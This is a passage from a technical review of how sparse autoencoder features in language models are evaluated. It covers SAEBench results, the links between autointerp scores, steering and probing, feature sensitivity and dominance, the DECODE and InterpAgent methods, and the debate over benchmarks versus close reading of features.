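Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction does not reliably bring better results on their other tests. In their main example, Matryoshka SAEs with 40 to 200 active features per token did best on five of the eight SAEBench tests, although two simpler designs, TopK and BatchTopK, reconstructed activity better. The lead of Matryoshka SAEs also grew with dictionary size, but a team that compared only reconstruction would have rejected them.

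The standard SAE design was the worst at preserving the model's predictions. But among dictionaries of 65,000 features, it had the best single-feature sparse probing scores of any design when more than 200 features were active per token.

The Matryoshka design often had no advantage above 200 active features per token, and its lead on spurious correlation removal disappeared on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a model this small represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

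SAEBench also mostly compares one proxy with another. One of its tests involves switching off the gender features in a classifier of professions, which few people need to do, and Chanin's work with planted features gave reasons to doubt that test. Matryoshka SAEs also recovered planted features best, so their advantage on SAEBench is probably real, but neither result shows that they are more useful in practice.

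### Interpretability and steering

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared autointerp scores with success at *steering*, which means changing a model's output by adding a feature's direction to the model's activity. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 features each, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity.

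The interpretability score was SAEBench's autointerp score. The steering score came from *AxBench*, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025. To steer with a feature, Wang and colleagues change the model's activity x to

x + α × m × d

where d is the feature's direction, m is a typical scale such as the feature's maximum activity, and α is the strength of the intervention. Suppose the feature's explanation is "cake" and someone asks the model about its favourite food. GPT-4o mini reads the steered answer and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: whether it includes the concept (C), whether it is relevant to the instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The score is the harmonic mean,

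steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any of the three is 0. A relevant answer about cake with some awkward phrasing might get 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. An answer that never mentions cake gets 0, however fluent it is. Wang and colleagues tested 100 random features per SAE on ten instructions. They used five instructions to choose the best of six strengths and the other five to calculate the score.

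They measured agreement between the two scores with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs of SAEs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Over all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Assuming no ties, the SAE with the higher autointerp score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of this agreement may come from overlap between the tests. GPT-4o mini looks for the concept in the feature's explanation, so a wrong explanation can lower both scores even if the feature strongly affects the output. Random error, on the other hand, makes the true relationship look weaker. According to the appendix of the October 2025 preprint by Wang and colleagues, each SAE's autointerp score is an average over 100 features, so its random error is about three times as large as it would be with 1,000.

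The preprint also shows how much time a good proxy could save. Its steering test took 15 to 23 hours per SAE, while autointerp took 8 to 12 minutes.

### Features chosen for steering

Many features have little effect on a model's output, so an average over random features may say little about the ones people would use. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with features selected for their effect. They amplified each feature while the model continued the phrase "From my experience," and measured the change in the probability of the most likely next token:

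change = ln(probability before / probability after)

If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2, its natural log changes by 0.92. The features with the largest changes, in either direction, were kept.

This selection roughly doubled the steering scores. The average rose from 0.13 to 0.33 for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.17 to 0.40 for Qwen 2.5 3B, and from 0.14 to 0.29 for Gemma 2 9B. These scores are still low on a scale that goes up to 2. Wang and colleagues also report a 52.52% improvement over the best earlier selection method, but they got this figure by subtracting that method's percentage gain over unselected features from their own. Compared directly, their average scores are 13% to 41% higher than the earlier method's.

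After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. The table shows both results by sparsity, with 15 SAEs in every row except the last.

| Active features per token | τ before selection | τ after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
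| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| All 90 SAEs | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Researchers normally use SAEs with 20 to 200 active features per token. In the three rows within that range, the average correlation is 0.36 before selection and 0.22 after, so autointerp may be a better guide for typical SAEs than the overall figures suggest. But each row has only 15 SAEs, so these values are very uncertain, and only the correlation of 0.54 is clearly different from zero.

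Wang and colleagues' analysis doesn't support their conclusion that interpretability is irrelevant, or possibly even harmful, for the features that steer best. They still measured interpretability on a random sample of features from each dictionary, not on the selected features, so the comparison can't show whether the best steering features are easy or hard to interpret. The new steering score is also noisier, and noise alone would lower the correlation. The preprint describes selections as small as one to five features in each direction, and the researchers kept whichever selection steered best.

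There is also no good evidence that the relationship becomes negative. The preprint reported a correlation of −0.07 after selection, but it measured steering improvement as a percentage gain. An SAE that improves from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 200%, while one that improves by the same amount from 0.2 to 0.4 gains only 100%. SAEs with higher autointerp scores tended to start with higher steering scores, so this measure is biased against them.

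The study's more modest conclusion is well supported. Someone who picks an SAE for steering by its autointerp score will often pick the wrong one, and steering also depends heavily on choosing the right features within the SAE.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Even a score that predicted which SAE is best for a task would have little practical value if a simpler method did the task better than any SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether simpler methods do better at *probing*, training a small classifier to detect something from a model's activity.

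They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. For the SAE probes, they selected features as SAEBench's sparse probing does, but kept 16 or 128 of them and fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the model's original activations and with four other standard techniques. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

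"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tests whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to the standard methods improves results. For each of 113 tasks, the study chose the method that did best on validation data and then measured it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test result.

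Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, because a classifier that starts from meaningful features should need less data. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, and sets in which between 5% and 95% of the examples were positive. SAE probes did not improve results on average in either case. SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression when some of the training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test text differed from the training text.

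In one of these failures, a feature explained as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature is not active on the French phrase. An autointerp test on English text would give this explanation a high score without revealing that the feature fails on French.

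Whether SAE probes appear to beat other probes depends heavily on the strength of the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, using each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text instead of its activity on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. After Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their post about the study, describes how promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

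Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues found that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at steering. Later work has weakened this finding by showing that the choice of features matters. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs steer well if researchers select the right features. They proposed choosing features that, when amplified, most increase the probability of the words associated with them. When Wang and colleagues tested this method, it raised average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.23–0.29, and a method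 of their own raised them further. However, they compared SAEs only with other SAEs, so their results do not show whether selected features now match simpler methods.

The evidence on probing has changed less. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues in which modified SAE probes beat the baselines on safety-related datasets. The SAE probes used the whole text while the baselines used a single token, so this comparison may have the same flaw as the earlier one.

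### Weak tools or misleading scores

These results support the conclusion that SAEs are weak tools and the separate conclusion that their scores overstate how useful they are. Suppose three dictionaries have autointerp scores of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, and their probes have AUCs of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84, while logistic regression on the original activations reaches 0.90. The autointerp score ranks the dictionaries in the same order as their probes' AUCs, but someone who wanted a good probe would still do better with logistic regression on the original activations.

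The probing results of Kantamneni and colleagues and of Google DeepMind are evidence that SAEs are weak tools for those tasks, but not that autointerp is flawed, because neither team checked whether dictionaries with higher autointerp scores made better probes. The steering study did make such a comparison and found that the score is a weak guide to usefulness.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes made from eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, a period in which reconstruction improved. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant, so better reconstruction brought little or no measurable benefit for probing.

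Even a perfect dictionary might not perform best at probing. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the model's true features might give a classifier only a mild advantage over ordinary logistic regression. If so, SAEs that do worse than logistic regression are a poor choice for probing, but they may still have found the right features.

Neither conclusion supports interpreting every feature. Interpreting all the features in a dictionary would not make its probes more accurate. Someone with a particular task in mind would learn more from testing the dictionary on that task against a strong baseline than from a complete set of feature labels.

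### Explanations for fraud analysts

The studies discussed so far measure usefulness without asking anyone to use an explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) did ask people, but it studied a different kind of explanation called *Shapley values*, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs. Suppose a fraud model gives a typical risk of 0.1 with no information about a payment, 0.4 given only the amount, 0.2 given only the country, and 0.7 given both. Adding the amount raises the risk by 0.3 if it is added before the country and by 0.5 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The country's value is 0.2, and the two values add up to the full increase of 0.6.

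The calculation requires deciding what the model receives when an input is "not known", such as zero, an average value or values from other cases. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions on five datasets, including real financial transactions. Their 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. In each review, they decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

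None of the standard metrics had a positive association with clarity or confidence. One version scored best on three metrics, which measured how few inputs it concentrated on, how well it distinguished between cases on either side of the decision, and how quickly its highest-ranked inputs restored the model's confidence. Yet the odds that participants would call it clear were only 0.68 times the average. The clearest version, with odds 1.52 times the average, tied for last on the third metric.

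No version reliably improved decision accuracy, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Three versions significantly increased confidence, with odds about 1.5 to 1.6 times those without an explanation. Greater confidence without greater accuracy could lead analysts to trust the model too much, so a metric that predicts confidence is not necessarily a good one.

These findings apply only partly to SAEs. A Shapley value explains one decision in terms of inputs that already have names, such as the amount of a payment, while an SAE explanation has to describe what a feature means across many texts. The Shapley metrics are also calculated from the model and the explanation, without any reader. In an autointerp test, a language model has to use the explanation to make predictions, which is closer to what a person would do with it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues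 also caution that results may differ for language. Their study is a good reason to test SAE explanations on the people who will use them, but it doesn't show that the explanations would do poorly.

### Interpretability for understanding

Defenders of SAEs can reply that their goal is to understand models, which neither steering nor probing measures. Both tasks start from a concept someone has already chosen. A probe for harmful requests needs labelled examples of them, whereas an SAE might reveal something nobody had thought to label. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may miss insights researchers gain by examining features by hand. Wang and colleagues expect feature explanations to remain valuable for uses such as filtering data.

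Kantamneni and colleagues' study contains two discoveries of this kind. One involved CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text was active on many sentences labelled grammatical, and most of those had errors. In a check of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Some of these differences are probably the models' mistakes, since native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check.

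The other discovery came from a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that distinguished the two fairly well responded mainly to punctuation. This worked because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about writing style.

Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that ordinary logistic regression could reveal both problems, and they count this against SAEs. But they ran these checks after SAE features had led them to the problems. Faults are much easier to find with a simple method when researchers already know what to look for, so the checks do not show that logistic regression would have led to the same discoveries. A fairer test would give one group of researchers SAE features and another group a simple classifier, without telling either what was wrong with the data.

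Pando comes close to such a test. Labelled SAE features gave no clear help there, though perhaps only because the SAEs had no features for the hidden rules. It is therefore fair to object that judging SAEs only by steering and probing leaves out understanding, but we still need evidence that people or models understand more with access to SAE features than without it.

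## What close reading of features finds that scores miss

Kantamneni and colleagues identified the faults in their datasets by looking at individual features, and no average score would have shown them. Close reading can also reveal faults in the features and in their explanations. A better benchmark could still replace close reading if it found the same faults.

### Features that miss their own kind of text

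If the heating-verb feature is active on "simmer" in dozens of recipes, a reader will assume it is active on "simmer" in the next one too. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests that assumption. For each feature, the researchers collect 15 short examples, ten with the strongest activity and five drawn in proportion to activity. They then ask GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write ten new, similar texts. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of these new texts that activate it.

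The language model works directly from the examples, without an explanation. When the researchers added one in early trials, the new texts activated the feature less often, probably because some explanations were too general.

The test was applied to a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with about a million features. Of 1,347 features with autointerp scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those were active on no more than a fifth. Autointerp tests rarely catch this fault because they take their active passages from text where the feature was active. A passage where the feature should have been active but wasn't can be included only by chance.

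To check whether GPT-4.1 mini had written poor texts, annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They called 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of other real examples. At least one annotator belonged to the research team, but the blinding makes this less of a concern.

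People may also miss whatever the language model missed. Suppose a feature is active on the verb "boil" only when it starts a sentence, and nobody notices. The feature then has a narrower meaning than it seems to, and its gaps are not arbitrary. Either way, someone using it to find text about heating would miss much of that text.

The 6% applies only to common features with short triggers. The researchers started with 10,000 random features and kept 2,061. They dropped features that had fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that were often inactive on their own examples when those were cut to about 20 tokens. The sample therefore leaves out features that are rare or depend on a long context, and these may well be harder to understand.

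Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features, but 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Since autointerp scores generally rise with dictionary size, a team that chose a dictionary by autointerp alone would tend to get features with more gaps. Finding the gaps requires new text, which a small model can generate for each feature in a single request. These results therefore support adding a sensitivity test to benchmarks more than they support reading every feature.

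### Meanings and duplicates that averages hide

A dictionary's average score gives every feature the same weight, although some features account for much more of the activity than others. Zhang and Wang define a feature's *dominance* on a token as its share of all feature activity there:

dominance of feature i = fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

Across more than 600 SAEs, the ten most frequently active features in each account for a median of 7.8% of the activity on a token, and for more than 30% in some SAEs. If these features are hard to understand, many explanations of the model's behaviour will be unreliable even when the SAE's average interpretability score is high.

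To score a feature, Zhang and Wang give a language model the explanation and three passages where the feature is weakly, moderately and strongly active. The model ranks the passages by how active the feature is, and the score is the share of trials in which it gets the whole order right. Guessing would give 17%. They tested this on 80 artificial features, comparing each correct explanation with one that swapped the strong and moderate cases. The correct explanation scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features. On tests that check only whether a feature is active, such as detection and fuzzing, it scored higher for at most 22.

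On real SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, and the other features averaged 64.1%. The gap is small, and about a third of the SAEs did not show it, but it is statistically clear and persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer explanations or compared features that were active equally often. The usual unweighted average of the four quarters would be 63.5%, only 1.7 points above the score for the dominant features.

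A low score also doesn't prove that a feature has several meanings, because a single meaning may be hard to express in the 15 words that the main test allows. Zhang and Wang provide better evidence from 210 SAEs they trained on artificial data with known concepts. Dominant features in these SAEs were less likely to represent only one concept, and the measurement didn't use a language model.

Dominant features also have more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter have 1.64 times as many of these near-duplicates as the average active feature.

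Some of these partners are hard to recognise because they are active on different text. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the test text, but only seven times together. Each feature would probably seem clear to someone who read it alone. But when Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither was active, the effects on the output were almost the same (cosine similarity 0.94). They call this pattern *sharding*, because the SAE has split one effect on the output among several features according to context.

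This is only one pair, and the split may be reasonable, since "the" and "whose" both tend to come before nouns. Of all pairs with similar directions, 21.5% are active on largely separate text, which is compatible with sharding but doesn't prove it. Reading features one at a time would seldom reveal such pairs, but a computer can find candidates by comparing directions, without a language model.

### DECODE: labelling a few features to diagnose them all

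A test can find only the kinds of fault that its designers had in mind. People can notice other kinds, but they cannot examine every feature. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled a few features from a dictionary of 16,384, taken from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and a classifier extended their labels to the rest. For each feature, the experts could examine 20 passages in which it was active, explanations by three language models, and three scores for each explanation.

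The experts first compared pairs of features with similar directions, then judged whether the explanations fitted, and finally diagnosed the ones that did not. The system chose which cases to show them, starting with typical cases, then those where its classifier had low confidence, and finally those where several classifiers gave conflicting results. The table gives the five final categories and the number of features in each after automatic labelling.

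| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | The explanations fit the active passages | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The explanations leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The explanations leave out a shared topic, field or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
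| Noisy activation | The active passages have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

Each of the three experts worked alone for about two hours and made between 138 and 168 manual labels. Many of these were intermediate decisions, so the experts assigned final categories by hand to only 88, 85 and 106 features, each less than 0.7% of the 16,384 in the dictionary. At $70 an hour for three-hour sessions, the experts cost about $630 in total. Spending a minute on every feature would take one expert about 270 hours and cost about $19,000.

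One of the experts' findings shows why it helps to read features side by side. A feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Both explanations were accurate, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

To check accuracy, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had put in a final category. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the researchers labelled these features separately, without seeing the experts' labels. The researcher then read Claude's reasons and decided the final labels. This took about eight hours. They measured agreement with *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories.

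| Labels compared with the reference set | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds on the scores, without experts | 0.36 |
| One expert, all labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, manual labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, automatic labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

The middle course's apparent success in the combined result comes entirely from manual labels, because every feature in the reference set had at least one. The result is not evidence about the other 16,151 features, which have only automatic labels. Those labels may be better than 0.23 to 0.29 suggests, since the system picked many of the reference features for their difficulty. Nobody has checked a random sample of the automatic labels, although one of the experts suggested that the system offer one.

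The classifier's poor results are probably due to its inputs. For the second and third steps, it receives 11 numbers per feature, which summarise the scores, the agreement between explanations and the feature's activity. It never receives the passages. Two of the three experts said that the scores had little or no influence on their decisions. The classifier therefore has to reproduce, largely from scores, judgements that the experts made by reading.

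The experts were still better than the thresholds at catching noisy features. They identified 67% to 87% of these features, while the thresholds caught 10% and classified 58% as well explained. But the experts recognised fewer of the features that really were well explained, 55% to 75% compared with 84% for the thresholds. Someone who wants to avoid relying on a meaningless feature would probably prefer the experts' labels.

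Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are unreliable for diagnosing individual features but consider them good enough to show that noisy activation is the main failure. In all three totals, it affects between 43% and 47% of the dictionary. A plain random sample would be better evidence. If an expert labelled 150 random features and called 45% of them noisy, the share for the whole dictionary by that expert's standards would be between about 37% and 53%, and no classifier would be needed. DECODE's labelled features can't be used this way because the system did not choose them at random, so its method is better suited to finding suspicious features than to estimating how common each problem is.

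### InterpAgent: testing an explanation in several rounds

Another way to put more work into each feature is to test its explanation, revise it and test it again. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, which does this without human help. It starts from an ordinary explanation, writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the model. It then scores the explanation on seven metrics, looks at the weakest results and proposes a revision. In the main experiment, it made up to four revisions.

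On 26 features, the loop cost an average of $0.0061 per feature with GPT-4o mini, about 34 times as much as a one-shot label. It needed 13 requests instead of one and took about three minutes instead of seven seconds. Labeling a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $100 with the loop and about $3 with one-shot labels. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate $0.124 per feature for the much larger GPT-5.4. They also estimate $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, a third of the measured cost, so the true figure for GPT-5.4 may be closer to $0.40.

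Spending more can produce a real correction. The first explanation of one Gemma feature was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The feature was no more active on prompts written to fit this explanation than on control prompts. The revised explanations identified informal French, and for the best of them, the feature was 2.5 standard deviations more active on matching prompts than on controls. All the revisions kept the reference to technology, which may be left over from the first attempt. The system also records every test and flags a feature as having several meanings when different explanations do about equally well.

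The evidence that revision helps in general is much weaker. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised explanation ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original was ranked against up to four revisions. If the scores of all five explanations differed only by chance, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The table shows how often each version ranked first in one run per model.

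| Model | Features | Original | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,500 | 39% | 9% | 18% | 16% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200 | 21% | 25% | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 17% | 17% | 22% | 22% | 23% |

The results for Gemini and Claude are close to an even split, and with GPT-4o mini the original explanation won more than twice as often as any single revision. The 80% benchmark for chance is not exact, because the revisions of a feature's explanation tend to resemble one another. If all four revisions were nearly identical, the benchmark could be as low as 50%. Even so, these figures don't show that the last explanation is usually better than the first.

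The system also picks the winner using the same seven metrics that guide the revisions, and some of them are questionable. Each explanation is tested on its own prompts, so one that is too narrow can still score well. Under Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's definition of fuzzing, the system highlights one or two tokens at random and counts how often a language model agrees that they activate the feature. Given a precise explanation, the model should usually disagree, so this metric may reward vagueness. A fairer test would compare only the first and last explanations, using ordinary text and a metric that the loop had not used.

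InterpAgent's other component may be more useful to someone looking for a particular kind of feature. It takes groups of prompts, such as harmful requests and ordinary ones, and tests every feature for a difference in activity between them. This avoids the risk of missing a rare feature in a random sample and the need to label the whole dictionary. In three layers of Gemma 2 2B, it found four features for harmful content after screening. In a small model trained on code, it recovered two of the four neurons that researchers had earlier identified by hand, but its prompt categories already included the two types of quotation mark that those neurons detect. The method can't find a feature for behaviour that none of the prompts elicit.

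### Understanding without a leaderboard

Some researchers doubt that better scores are the right goal. They argue that in most of machine learning, public benchmarks compare a system's answers with known correct ones, so an attractive but bad idea soon gets a low score and the field can progress even with careless statistics. Interpretability lacks this safeguard because nobody knows the correct account of what happens inside a real model, so researchers who chase higher scores can fool themselves for a long time. They point out that several methods, including SAEs, attracted great excitement before stronger tests showed that many early findings were noise or held only in selected cases.

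The critics also cite an experiment that applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, an old microprocessor whose workings are fully known. The methods produced plausible results that did not explain how the chip works. The obvious remedy is to use models with planted features or rules, but researchers who train such a model realistically can't be sure what it has learned, and a model forced to learn a particular rule may no longer resemble a real one. The critics therefore want researchers to ask of every result how they might be fooling themselves, and to devise a test that would reveal it.

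Much of the evidence on interpretability benchmarks supports this warning. A scorer could pass a fuzzing test by looking at where the marks were, and SAEs for models with random weights got high autointerp scores. But researchers found these faults by running controls, which are also systematic, numerical tests.

The case for benchmarks is that researchers can fool themselves even more easily when they read features unsystematically. In a dictionary of thousands of features, they can nearly always find a few that support a favourite theory. The "sta" pair is a memorable example of incoherent splitting, but the experts assigned only 18 to 57 of the 16,384 features to that category. Even if they missed most cases, the problem would be rare in this dictionary, which the example alone doesn't show.

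Readers can also think they understand a feature when they don't. Colin and colleagues found that people's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a feature. In DECODE, one expert read the machine's explanations before the passages, rejected three features because the passages did not seem to fit, and later reversed all three decisions. The two experts who read the passages first did not have this problem. In the microprocessor experiment, detailed study of a single chip also produced misleading results, and researchers could recognise the failure only because they knew the right answer.

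The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because the critics are not defending unsystematic reading. Close reading can follow strict rules. Readers can examine features chosen at random, write down what should activate each one before seeing any score, test those predictions on new text, and report the failures along with the successes. The blind ratings by Bricken and colleagues were a step in this direction.

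Benchmark designers, for their part, need close reading to find out what their tests miss, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their absorption test.
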